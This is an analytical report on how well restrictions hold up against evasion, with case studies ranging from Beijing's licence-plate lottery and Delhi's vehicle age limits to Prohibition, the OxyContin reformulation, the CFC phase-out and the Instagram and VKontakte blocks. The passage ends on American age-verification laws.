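Shanghai has auctioned its number plates since the 1990s. The average price rose from 39,000 yuan in 2010 to 81,000 yuan in 2015. According to the economist Brian Viard, an auction leaves little reason for illegal trade because anyone willing to pay a winner more for the plate would have outbid them. A lottery gives plates to some people who value them only slightly, and a ban on transfers stops them from selling to people who value them more.

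Beijing's lottery gives the scarcity premium to winners, who can turn it into cash only by breaking the law. An auction gives the premium to the city instead, but people who are outbid still want to drive, so they still have an incentive to register a car in another city.

Lotteries have a political advantage over auctions. In a survey reported by Li, fewer than 10% of Beijing residents preferred an auction, although most accepted the need for rationing. But according to Daljord and colleagues, Li estimated that the lottery left society about 30 billion yuan worse off than an auction would have. *The Welfare Cost of Beijing’s Lottery Policy* puts the difference at about 20 billion yuan, based on people's direct answers about what they would pay. Guangzhou, Tianjin, Hangzhou and Shenzhen later compromised by allocating some plates by lottery and some by auction.

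### New York's taxi medallions

Freezing licences to provide a service creates a further difficulty, because customers can switch to services the freeze does not cover. New York limited the number of its taxi licences, known as medallions, in 1937. The total settled at 11,787 after the Second World War, stayed there until 1996, and is still below 14,000. Unlicensed cabs came to serve neighbourhoods outside central Manhattan where medallion taxis seldom went. In the 1980s the city began to license many of these cars as for-hire vehicles, which could take bookings but not street hails.

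Uber and its competitors later expanded under the for-hire licence, which had no cap. By the city's count, for-hire vehicles grew from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000 in 2018. Over roughly the same period, the price of a medallion fell from a peak of more than a million dollars to less than $200,000. The city had issued few new medallions, but the medallion cap no longer limited the number of cars carrying passengers, and most of the growth was legal.

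The 2018 freeze on new for-hire licences closed this route. Its effect is hard to measure because the pandemic cut demand for taxis in March 2020, less than two years after the freeze began. A before-and-after count of cars would mix the effects of the freeze, the pandemic and the exemptions for wheelchair-accessible and electric vehicles.

### Singapore's expiring certificates

Singapore gives car owners strong reasons to comply with its system of ten-year certificates. An owner can renew a certificate at a price based on the average cost over the previous three months, according to MoneySmart's *Guide to COE Rebates, PARF Rebates, & PQP in Singapore (2026)*. An owner who gives up a car no more than ten years old may receive a partial refund of its registration fee, with larger refunds for younger cars, according to LTA's *Preferential Additional Registration Fee (PARF) & COE Rebate*.

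Owners receive any refund only after scrapping the car, exporting it or storing it in an export zone. According to LTA, keeping the car or failing to submit proof of disposal on time is an offence. The authority can therefore start an investigation when paperwork is missing, without first catching someone driving the car.

Some deregistered cars are still driven. The Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Enforcement Actions against Retention and Usage of Deregistered Vehicles* (2026) reports about 2,500 violations a year over three years and 415 vehicles seized in total, in a country with about a million registered vehicles. The newspaper Tabla reports that the authority has found cars on the road after their owners had declared them exported. It investigated 39 cases of deregistered cars on the road in 2023, 75 in 2024, and 122 in the first five months of 2026.

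It isn't clear whether these figures show more evasion or better detection. LTA's *Three Individuals Charged for Using Deregistered Vehicles* (2026) describes the investigations as part of stepped-up enforcement, which would raise the number of cases even if illegal use stayed the same. Some of this use is also harmful in other ways. Deregistered vehicles were involved in more than 80 crimes and traffic violations in 2025, according to the Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Data on Illegal Use of Deregistered Vehicles*.

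### Delhi's age limits

India's environmental court barred vehicles more than 15 years old from Delhi's roads in 2014, and diesel vehicles more than 10 years old from the wider capital region in 2015. In 2018 the Supreme Court ordered the authorities to impound vehicles that broke these rules. Many old vehicles stayed on the road, so in April 2025 the region's Commission for Air Quality Management (CAQM) ordered Delhi's fuel stations to refuse them fuel from 1 July.

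Fuel stations look like a good place to enforce such a rule because every petrol or diesel vehicle has to visit one. About 500 stations installed number-plate cameras, and owners of over-age cars faced a 10,000-rupee penalty and the loss of their vehicles (The Week, *EOL vehicles will be impounded at fuel stations from July 1 CAQM*, 2025). On the second day, cameras flagged 78 vehicles and officials impounded seven (NDTV, *78 Vehicles Caught On Camera On Day 2*, 2025).

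On the third day, the Delhi government asked for the ban to stop. According to CAQM's *Amendment to Direction No. 89* (2025), the government said that the cameras were unreliable and had trouble with some number plates, and that the system lacked full access to neighbouring states' vehicle records. It also feared that an illegal cross-border fuel market might develop, because owners could buy fuel in the next district, where the ban did not yet apply. In a second letter, it argued that the rule was unfair because the same vehicles remained legal elsewhere in India, and because it was based only on a vehicle's age, not its condition or emissions.

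CAQM postponed the fuel ban until November so that Delhi and five neighbouring districts could start together. In August the Supreme Court told the authorities not to act against owners solely because of their vehicles' age, and in October CAQM suspended the ban. In December the court narrowed its protection, allowing officials to act again against over-age vehicles that fell below BS-IV, an emissions standard dating from 2010 (Bawa, 2025, *Supreme Court Allows Ban Of 10-Year-Old Diesel & 15-Year-Old Petrol Vehicles*).

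Over-age cars were then refused fuel again, because Delhi made a pollution certificate compulsory for buying it and the testing centres' software would not issue one to an over-age car, even if the car passed the test. ThePrint's *No clarity on scope of ‘End-of-Life’ vehicles, Volvo owner moves Supreme Court* (2026) describes a diesel Volvo that turned ten in February 2026. It met the BS-IV standard and was registered until 2031, but its owner could no longer buy fuel for it. *We Want Only BS6 Vehicles In Delhi* (Saxena, 2026) reports that when a lawyer raised the problem in November 2026, a judge replied that the court wanted only cars meeting the newest standard, BS-VI, in Delhi.

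Hindustan Times' *2.3 million end-of-life vehicles still plying in NCR* reports CAQM's count of 2.54 million over-age vehicles in the capital region. About 7% of them (185,000) were scrapped or given permission to leave the region between January and October 2026. Some of the other 2.36 million are within the rules, because the December order protects vehicles that meet the BS-IV standard. The count also comes from a registration database, so it may include vehicles that nobody drives. According to the motoring site MotorBeam, an official estimate in 2025 put the number of over-age vehicles in Delhi alone at 6.2 million, while the 2026 count of active ones there is about 850,000. The gap is too large to use either number to measure illegal driving without knowing how officials compiled it.

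### Why Singapore could enforce expiry and Delhi could not

Car buyers in Singapore know before they pay when their certificate will expire. Delhi's limits cut short registrations that owners already held, which gave them a grievance that politicians and judges took seriously. Owners in Singapore can also pay to keep the car legally, and those who decline must prove they disposed of it. Delhi relied mainly on catching vehicles in use, and in November 2026 CAQM was still recommending incentives for owners to scrap them.

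Geography also helps Singapore. It is an island with two road links to Malaysia, while Delhi borders districts where drivers could buy fuel freely in July 2025. Even so, LTA alleges that one deregistered car went through the Woodlands border checkpoint many times in 2024 and 2025.

Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Singapore is also much richer, so its drivers can more easily afford to replace a car. But Delhi's fuel ban ran into trouble within days, before most owners could find a way around it. The immediate causes were faulty cameras, a boundary that drivers could easily cross and the loss of government support.

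### The 1986 freeze on machine guns

The United States froze its stock of civilian machine guns in May 1986. Guns already on the federal register remained legal to own and sell with government approval, but civilians could no longer register new ones. About 176,000 of these older guns remain transferable, and many now sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The high price shows that the freeze made legal machine guns scarce, but it doesn't measure how many people own illegal ones.

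Conversion devices make an ordinary gun fire automatically, and US law treats them as machine guns. The number taken into custody is a partial indicator of the illegal supply. ATF, the federal firearms agency, took in 814 between 2012 and 2016 and 5,454 between 2017 and 2021, nearly seven times as many. The 1986 freeze had not changed, but the devices had become cheap to make. A freeze can therefore hold while evasion is expensive and weaken decades later when the cost falls. This is also a concern for AI, because reaching a given capability becomes cheaper over time.

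These counts begin 26 years after the freeze, so they provide no evidence of how well it worked in its early decades. Police also find more conversion devices as they learn to recognise them, so illegal ownership may have grown by less than the sevenfold rise in the counts. The total number in circulation is unknown, because ATF can count only the devices that reach it.

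## Historical records: bans that leaked and bans that largely held

When the United States banned alcohol in January 1920, reliable figures on drinking ended along with lawful sales. Researchers have since used deaths, arrests and hospital records to estimate how much Americans drank, and their results range from a large fall to a possible rise. Two later restrictions left better evidence. In 2010 the maker of the painkiller OxyContin changed its pills to make them harder to misuse, and from the late 1980s an international treaty phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

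### Alcohol Prohibition

*Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimated drinking from statistics on mortality, mental health and crime. It found that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose within several years to 60–70%. Drinking barely changed immediately after repeal in December 1933, and took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

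The displacement share was about 30% at first and 60–70% later, assuming that all drinking was lawful before the ban and none was lawful during it, and that people would otherwise have kept drinking as much as before. The true shares would be somewhat lower, because many states already had their own bans before 1920 and doctors could still prescribe liquor afterwards.

A 1921 study would therefore have found that Prohibition had cut drinking by more than two-thirds, and a 1929 study that it had cut drinking by about a third. Drinkers' response to price doesn't easily explain the recovery, because a steady high price should have led them to cut back further over time. More likely, alcohol became cheaper or easier to find as illegal suppliers established themselves, or people became keener to drink.

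*Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) describes many sources of alcohol that remained during Prohibition. Druggists could dispense liquor as medicine, and factories could still make industrial alcohol, some of which ended up in drinks. Smugglers could bring alcohol across the country's long borders. Above all, people made alcohol at home or in small workshops, which were too numerous for even vigorous enforcement to shut down.

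### Why estimates of Prohibition differ

Dills and Miron used data on deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease caused mostly by alcohol. The death rate averaged 7.3 per 100,000 people during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years between 1900 and 1997. Earlier writers had compared individual years, such as 1915 and 1925, and concluded that Prohibition cut cirrhosis by almost half.

That comparison is flawed because most of the fall came before the ban. The death rate began to decline in 1908, fell faster from about 1916, and had almost reached its low point by 1919. State bans don't seem to explain this early decline. In 1918, more than half of Americans still lived in states that allowed alcohol, and cirrhosis fell most steeply in such states, including New York and Pennsylvania.

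Federal restrictions before 1920 are a better candidate for explaining the fall in cirrhosis deaths. Congress closed the distilleries in 1917 and the breweries in 1918, then banned sales of alcoholic drinks from July 1919. Dills and Miron doubt that these measures had much effect, because people could drink existing stocks and Congress provided no money for enforcement. They point out that the First World War and the 1918 flu killed many people who might otherwise have died of cirrhosis, and that immigration had dropped sharply. But they can't rule out that the early restrictions mattered.

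To separate Prohibition from these other influences, they modelled each state's cirrhosis rate using the previous year's rate, alcohol taxes, incomes, the age of the population and a separate allowance for 1917–19. They also included the British cirrhosis rate as a rough measure of changing attitudes to drink. They then simulated cirrhosis rates without Prohibition. Across 20 versions of the model, the estimates of Prohibition's effect ranged from a 31% reduction in cirrhosis to a 21% increase, with an average reduction of 12.6%. They summarise the effect as a reduction of 10–20%.

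Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, took a similar approach and was even more sceptical. He concluded that Prohibition had a "modest and possibly even a positive effect" on drinking. A positive effect here means more drinking than the model predicts for the same years without a ban, not more than in 1910.

| | Evidence | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
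| Earlier writers | Cirrhosis deaths | Years before and during the ban | Down by almost 50% |
| Miron and Zwiebel | Deaths, mental health and crime | Level before the ban | Drinking down 70%, later 30–40% |
| Dills and Miron | Cirrhosis deaths | Simulated years without a ban | Down 10–20% |
| Miron | A proxy for drinking | Estimated years without a ban | Small fall or possible rise |

Estimates of Prohibition's effect differ partly because they use different baselines. Measuring from the restrictions of 1917–19 gives a much larger effect than measuring from 1920. The same choice arises with the British vape ban, whose effect could be measured from the announcement, after which use began to fall, or from the date the ban took effect.

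Part of the remaining difference between the estimates disappears when the fall in cirrhosis deaths is converted into a fall in drinking. Dills and Miron estimate that a 1% change in alcohol consumption changes cirrhosis deaths by only 0.4–0.7%. If that ratio held during Prohibition, a 10–20% fall in cirrhosis would correspond to a fall in drinking of roughly 14–43%, a range that includes Miron and Zwiebel's figure for the later years. Cirrhosis also reflects heavy drinking more than moderate drinking, and moderate drinkers may have cut back by a different amount.

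On the conventional view, alcohol prices rose by about 500% during the ban. Dills and Miron calculate that cirrhosis should then have almost vanished if demand was as elastic as many studies find. That it didn't could mean that heavy drinkers hardly respond to price, or that the ban made alcohol more attractive.

The price figures may also be wrong. The usual sources don't adjust for general inflation of about 75% over the period, and the lowest prices they report for some drinks were below pre-ban prices. After adjusting for inflation, a sixfold rise becomes about 3.4-fold. If drinking was then at 65% of its old level and only price had changed, the elasticity would be about -0.35, which is inelastic but not implausibly so. But nobody knows what the average drinker paid, so this only shows that the two sets of estimates could both be roughly right.

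The aftermath of repeal is just as hard to interpret. Drinking didn't jump when Prohibition ended in 1933, though one might expect a jump if the ban had still been holding drinking down by a third. The ban may have stopped working by then. Alternatively, a generation may have grown up drinking less, or people may not have been able to afford more during the Depression. The slow rise over the following decade fits either of the last two explanations.

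### The OxyContin reformulation

OxyContin is a prescription opioid painkiller that releases its active ingredient, oxycodone, over 12 hours. The original pills were easy to tamper with, and many people misused them to get the full dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced them with a version that was much harder to misuse this way. Patients who took the pills as prescribed could continue as before.

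The change differs from a ban because the people it affected were mostly misusing the drug already, but it is still a useful test of what happens when a product that people depend on becomes harder to use. Purdue was the only lawful maker, so no other company could supply the old pills. Nationally, the number of people who reported misusing OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Heroin deaths, which had been fairly stable for a decade, more than tripled over the same period.

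That timing could be a coincidence, since states were also introducing other opioid policies. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) therefore compared states. If the new pills were pushing people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Before the change, the misuse rate ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island and had almost no correlation with heroin deaths.

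After 2010, heroin deaths rose more in states that had started with more misuse. For each additional percentage point of initial misuse, a state's misuse rate fell by a further 0.8 percentage points and its heroin death rate rose by a further 2.5 per 100,000 by 2013. Dividing the second figure by the first, Alpert and colleagues estimate that each percentage-point reduction in misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people.

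Alpert and colleagues tested several other explanations. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths once they controlled for OxyContin misuse. The result also held when they left out Florida, which had closed many clinics that sold opioids freely, and heroin prices had not fallen further in the states with more OxyContin misuse. A remaining objection is that heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. The researchers accept that deaths crept up from 2007, but that earlier rise doesn't explain why deaths suddenly accelerated after the pills changed.

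The national heroin death rate rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues calculate that it would have risen by only 21% without the new pills, so the change may account for as much as 80% of the increase. This figure is less certain than the comparison between states because it requires an estimate for a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) fitted separate trends before and after each possible turning point between 2009 and 2011, then looked for the date when the two differed most. That date was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a clear drop at that time, so a general change in prescribing is an unlikely cause.

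They also divided the states into four groups by how much oxycodone each received and how many heroin deaths each had before the change. The second measure stands in for how easy heroin was to find. Heroin deaths accelerated most in states that ranked high on both measures, fast enough to double the earlier death rate in about a year and a half.

### Whether the switch to heroin increased total harm

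Heroin is more lethal than OxyContin, so the change could have increased total harm even if only a minority switched. Alpert and colleagues found no clear effect on total overdose deaths in the first three years. Their estimates lean towards an increase but are too imprecise to rule out a fall.

Evans and colleagues' study divides states into four groups by how common oxycodone and heroin were. In three of them, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the change. In the fourth, where both drugs were common, deaths grew slightly faster, if anything. Among states with a lot of oxycodone, the difference between those with more heroin and those with less was too large to put down to chance. The restriction may therefore have saved lives only where heroin, the dangerous substitute, was scarce.

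Nobody counted the people who switched, so we don't know how much more harmful each switch was. The same number of deaths could come from a few people at very high risk or from more people at moderate risk. In a survey of OxyContin users in treatment, about a third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that third had moved to heroin. But in a national survey covering 2010 to 2014, fewer than 1% of people who had recently used painkillers recreationally said they had ever tried heroin. The first survey covered people with severe addictions, while the second included many who had taken only a few pills.

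Treatment records suggest the number was not tiny. Alpert and colleagues found that by 2012, for each extra percentage point of initial OxyContin misuse, heroin treatment admissions had risen by about 51 per 100,000 people and heroin deaths by 1.7. That is about 30 admissions per death, although some people may have been admitted more than once.

Three years may also be too short to judge the 2010 change. It came too late for people who were already addicted, but it could have stopped others from starting. Alpert and colleagues raise this possibility, which would make the long-run effect better than the short-run one, the reverse of what happened under Prohibition. But they also found signs that some users had moved to synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, which are more dangerous than oxycodone. Fentanyl spread through the heroin supply from about 2013, so it is hard to tell how much the 2010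 change affected later death rates.

### The phase-out of CFCs

Manufacturers once used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production in stages. Richer countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010.

The gap between the two deadlines encouraged smuggling. In the 1990s many Americans and Europeans still owned refrigerators and car air conditioners that needed CFCs, while factories in developing countries could legally make them. Smugglers brought some of these CFCs into countries where new supplies had become scarce and expensive. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed to require licences for imports and exports, which made illegal shipments easier to identify. Demand for CFCs was also temporary, because new equipment used other chemicals and the old equipment eventually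 wore out.

The more serious violation came later and involved CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in foam and which still accounts for about a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the ozone layer. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, but *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) estimated that emissions rose from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–12 to 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–16.

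Scientists could detect this because CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years and spreads around the world to remote stations that measure it. Natural processes remove about 2% a year, according to the Associated Press (2018), so its concentration should fall steadily once emissions are low enough. But after 2012 it fell only about half as fast as before.

A change in air circulation could have slowed the decline without any new emissions, but Montzka and colleagues found two other signs of new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, as expected if emissions in the north had increased. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 also began to rise and fall together with other industrial gases in air arriving from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2012.

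They concluded that changes in air circulation could explain at most half of the apparent increase. Old foam also releases CFC-11, but the rate of release would have had to double in 15 years to match the measurements. Most likely, someone was making CFC-11 without reporting it. An outside scientist quoted by the Associated Press called it "rogue production".

Further measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities acted against illegal producers. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to roughly their level before 2013. The monitoring worked, but slowly, since about five years passed between the start of the increase and the published report of it.

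### How large the CFC violation was

Emissions of CFC-11 peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. The increase of 13,000 tonnes is about 4% of that peak, or 2% if air circulation explains half the increase. Even with the increase, emissions in 2014–16 were 81% below the peak. In *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*, Rigby, who helped expose the violation, still described the treaty as extremely successful.

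These percentages may understate the illegal trade. Foam retains much of the CFC-11 used to make it, so producers may have made considerably more than 13,000 tonnes a year. The baseline is also uncertain, because emissions stayed level before 2012 when they should have been falling as old foam lost its remaining CFC-11.

Montzka and colleagues report that old products held about 1.42 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008. At one of the leak rates they consider, 3.2% of the remainder each year, I roughly calculate that these products would have emitted about 36,000 tonnes in 2015. The unexplained amount would then be 31,000 tonnes, or 9% of the peak, instead of 13,000. Errors in the estimate of what the old products held may explain some of the gap.

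The leak was small compared with the reduction on either baseline, and each illegal tonne did no more damage to the ozone layer than a lawful one. The harm multiple was therefore about one, so any fall in total emissions also reduced harm. By contrast, when a restriction moves people from a prescription painkiller to heroin, total use can fall without reducing harm. According to Montzka and colleagues, the violation still slowed the decline of ozone-depleting chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about 22% over three years.

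### Why the CFC ban held better

Supply is the most obvious difference. Making CFCs takes a chemical plant, and a fairly small number of companies made most of them when the treaty began. Governments could regulate these companies directly, whereas Prohibition agents had to police a product that anyone could make in a kitchen. The number of lawful producers matters less if an unlawful substitute is already on sale. For example, Purdue controlled the entire supply of OxyContin, but its customers could still buy heroin.

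Users of CFCs also had legal substitutes. People wanted cold food and insulated buildings, and other chemicals could provide both. Someone who wanted to get drunk in 1925 had no comparable legal option. The new OxyContin pills were a good substitute for patients in pain but a poor one for people seeking a high, whom the change was meant to stop.

The staged schedule gave companies time to develop these alternatives, and richer countries helped pay for the switch in poorer ones. Purdue, by contrast, changed its pills within a week and without public notice. But smuggling flourished under the CFC schedule while production was legal in some countries and banned in others. The treaty addressed part of this problem by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which reduced the advantage of staying out.

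Atmospheric monitoring meant that governments did not have to trust the reports of the countries and companies they were regulating, although it could not prevent illegal production. It is the hardest part of the ban to copy, because few banned products end up in air that anyone can sample.

### What these comparisons can support

Three cases are too few to show which of these features mattered most. The CFC ban combined few producers, good substitutes, a long schedule, trade rules and independent monitoring, while Prohibition had none of them to the same degree. Any one of these features might explain the different results, but so might something else, such as people's much stronger attachment to alcohol than to CFCs.

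Comparisons within a case are more informative than comparisons between cases because more stays the same. The Montreal Protocol applied similar rules to CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113, and the same stations monitored all three, yet only CFC-11 showed a sustained rise in emissions. A likely reason is that some foam makers still found CFC-11 cheaper or better than the alternatives, since the treaty's design can't explain the difference. Comparing states with more and less heroin is useful because it also holds more constant.

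The choice of cases can also determine the conclusion. Prohibition and the Montreal Protocol are famous largely because one is seen as a failure and the other as a success, and a writer who wanted to show that bans always fail, or that good design makes them work, could pick examples to match. Whether a ban counts as a success also depends on the standard used. Miron and Zwiebel's later figures imply that Prohibition still cut drinking by a third, which would count as a success for many public-health measures, while people smuggled CFCs and produced them secretly despite the ban.

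A fairer test would include every ban of a certain kind, chosen before anyone looked at the results. The American states come close to this, because 32 of them passed their own alcohol bans before 1920. Dills and Miron found that these laws had little effect on cirrhosis, with estimates ranging from a 6% reduction to a 10% increase depending on the years covered. But many of the laws were weak. Alabama let each citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. The states with bans were also mostly rural and tended to have little cirrhosis already, so their experience is a poor guide to what a strict ban would have done in New York.

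## Experiments and event studies: blocked websites and apps

Website blocks are easier to study than Prohibition, for which researchers had to use death rates to estimate how much Americans drank. A block starts on a known day, and people who get round it often leave a digital record. In the cases below, evasion cost users little or nothing and carried almost no risk of punishment, so the results show what people do when a rule relies mainly on inconvenience.

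### China's block of Instagram

On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram. Twitter had been blocked since 2009 and Facebook was also blocked, but Instagram was among the 100 most downloaded iPhone apps in the country. People on the mainland need a tool such as a virtual private network (VPN) to reach a blocked site, and many businesses there also use VPNs for ordinary purposes.

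The political scientists Hobbs and Roberts (2018) collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October 2014 that were tagged with a location in mainland China. Once the block began, posting from the mainland required a VPN or a similar tool, so everyone who posted from there was evading the block. On an average day, 6,368 people in the sample posted before the block and 3,376 after it. The daily number of users after the block was therefore about 53% of the earlier number, which is also the displacement share for the first month.

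This percentage compares daily counts, so part of the fall may come from people who stayed but posted less often. People who tag their location may also behave differently from those who don't. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people kept using Instagram, but this depends on rough assumptions about how many users tag their posts.

Some of those who stayed may already have had a VPN, though a rush of downloads suggests that many did not. On the day of the block, four of the top ten free productivity apps for iPhones in China were VPNs, up from none the day before. One of them had climbed from 1,229th to sixth.

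A download ranking shows that many people wanted a VPN that day, but not how many or whether they were still using it a few weeks later. The Instagram posts are better evidence of continued use because they cover the following month.

The people who stayed on Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left. They had more to lose, so they had more reason to get around the block. The block did not draw curious newcomers to Instagram, although censorship sometimes does this by publicising what it forbids.

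### The gateway effect

People who got a VPN to keep using Instagram after China blocked it could also reach everything else that China had blocked, including services they had never tried. Hobbs and Roberts call this the gateway effect.

Hobbs and Roberts estimate that before the Instagram block, about 160,000 people tweeted from mainland China each day, or 0.026% of its internet users, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong, which has no such filtering. On the day of the block, new Twitter sign-ups from mainland China rose by more than 600%, and downloads of the Twitter and Facebook apps peaked.

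Politically sensitive Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked also had about 160,000 more views than in the previous week. The counts are worldwide, so some of the extra readers may have been outside China. But these readers looked at pages on China's leaders and the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown as well as Hong Kong, as one might expect of people seeing uncensored material for the first time.

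Hobbs and Roberts think it unlikely that the protests themselves sent people to Twitter for news, because mainland Twitter use did not increase significantly in the first two days of protest, and use in Hong Kong did not jump when the mainland's did. The newcomers also showed little interest in politics at first. Almost 80% of the accounts they first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or sports figures. Only 1% of their first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics, compared with 3% for established users, but the gap had largely closed by their second day on the site.

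Some of the effect lasted. About six times the usual number of people joined Twitter in the week after the block. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, about three times as many of them discussed his death as would be expected from a normal week's sign-ups, so each was about half as likely to discuss it as someone who joined in a normal week.

The block roughly halved the use of Instagram, its target, but it also gave many people access to sites that the government had considered dangerous enough to block years earlier. An evaluation that counted only Instagram users would miss this second effect, which worked against the government's aim.

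A crisis can also lead people to evade censorship, even without a new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, found that the outbreak led more people to evade censorship, and that they then read long-censored material unrelated to the virus. Having the tool seems to affect what people go on to read more than their original reason for getting it.

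Access through VPNs can also become harder again. VPN users in China began reporting trouble in November 2014, and by January 2015 the government had reportedly strengthened its filtering. Hobbs and Roberts can't show that this was a response to the rush to VPNs after Instagram was blocked, but such a response would have made sense.

### Free access for students in Beijing

Hobbs and Roberts studied people who had just lost something they used, whereas Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, asked what people would do with access they had never had. In November 2015 they recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside the 331 who already used a tool to bypass censorship, and gave a random two-thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to such a tool, which normally cost $25 a month. The service recorded which foreign sites the students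 visited.

Only 55% of the students activated the free subscription, despite repeated reminders. The researchers also gave 100 randomly chosen students a subscription to a Chinese video service, and 86% activated it within a week, so apathy about free offers doesn't explain the lower rate. Of those who activated the censorship-circumvention tool, 27% did not go on to use it regularly. Without further encouragement, then, about 40% of the students who received free access became regular users.

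These regular users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly services such as Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. They spent almost no time on foreign news, and fewer than 5% visited foreign news sites more than twice a week. The low demand that Chen and Yang describe is therefore for censored news, while interest in the open internet generally was moderate.

The researchers also tried to raise demand. For two months they sent some students newsletters about foreign news sites, which had little effect. For another two months they offered $2.50 for each correct answer to quizzes based on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. Students who received this encouragement were 14 percentage points more likely to activate the tool than those who received access alone. During the quizzes, those who had activated it spent 5.6 minutes a week on the newspaper's site.

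The increase continued after the payments stopped. The students had probably underestimated how useful the news would be until they read some. Chen and Yang conclude that neither ignorance of foreign newspapers nor fear of the authorities had been the main obstacle, since the newsletters should have told students about the newspapers and a payment of $2.50 would hardly have overcome their fear. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang adds that his subjects had grown up with a filtered internet, which can itself keep demand low.

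At the end of the experiment, the researchers offered everyone a subscription at $4.50 a month. About 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew. Of the students given access without encouragement, 55% activated the tool, about 40% used it regularly and nearly 21% intended to pay to renew. A study that measured evasion by downloads or activations would therefore have found more than twice as much demand as one that counted renewals.

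The results come mostly from one elite university, where 22% of the recruits already used such tools. Chen and Yang estimate that only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly buy them. They also excluded students who already had access, the group that wanted it most, so the 55% describes only the remaining students.

### Ukraine's ban of VKontakte

In May 2017 Ukraine's president ordered internet providers to block several Russian websites, including VKontakte (VK), a social network similar to Facebook. Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed separatists and wanted to curb Russian propaganda and surveillance. In the month before the ban, about 20 million people, or 78% of the country's internet users, had a VK account, according to the Human Rights Watch statement *Ukraine: Revoke Ban on Dozens of Russian Web Companies*. Users could legally bypass the block.

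In *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, Golovchenko (2022) compared VK users in Ukraine living within 50 km of Crimea with users in Crimea, which Russia controlled and where Ukraine's May 2017 ban on VK did not apply. Activity in the two areas had followed a similar trend before the ban, so Crimea suggests what would have happened without it. In a summary for The Journal of Politics blog (2021), he reports that at least 90% of users in the blocked area were still logging on a month or more later. But they posted much less than before.

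The displacement share therefore depends on whether one counts people or activity. If 90 out of 100 users stay and each posts half as often, the share is 90% counted by people and 45% counted by posts. Golovchenko's result also suggests that part of the halving in the Instagram figures may have come from people who could still reach Instagram but did so less often.

His comparison could understate the effect, because the ban may also have reduced posting in the comparison group. VK users in Crimea presumably had friends on the other side of the border, and may have posted less once those friends became less active.

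Golovchenko attributes the fall in activity to small delays. Logging on took a few more seconds and some extra effort, and many people evidently decided that posting wasn't worth the trouble. Pro-Russian users cut back as much as pro-Ukrainian ones. He argues that a ban of this kind can work if it slows people down, if they have a similar service to move to, and if the banned service is already well known.

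Other figures also show a large fall. *Ukraine Blocks Russian Social Networks* (Sukhankin, 2017) reported that Russian sites immediately lost about half their Ukrainian traffic. *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (Euromaidan Press, 2019) describes a study of more than 300,000 profiles, in which Ukrainian analysts working for NATO's strategic communications centre found that the number of active users had dropped to about a third of its previous level. This is compatible with 90% still logging on after a month if many of them stopped later, or if the analysts required more than a login to count someone as active.

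The analysts also found that the remaining users were more closely connected to each other, more radical and more hostile to Ukraine. If they are right, the average remaining user did more of the harm that the ban was meant to prevent. The ban need not have radicalised anyone, because moderate users may have left. But that explanation is hard to reconcile with Golovchenko's finding that both political camps cut back equally. For both to be true, either the most committed users behaved differently from the broader pro-Russian group, or the mix of users changed after the period he studied. Even if the remaining users became more extreme, VK lost most of its audience, and a radical group with fewer readers may do less harm overall.

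### American age checks for pornography

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring pornography websites to check that visitors were adults, using identity documents or something comparable. The Supreme Court upheld a similar Texas law in June 2025. Twenty-five states had such laws in force by January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026).

Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone in almost all of these states, including adults. Its customers therefore lost more access than the law required, as Anthropic's customers did when it switched off two models in June 2026. Pornhub's two largest competitors, which are based abroad, ignored the laws.

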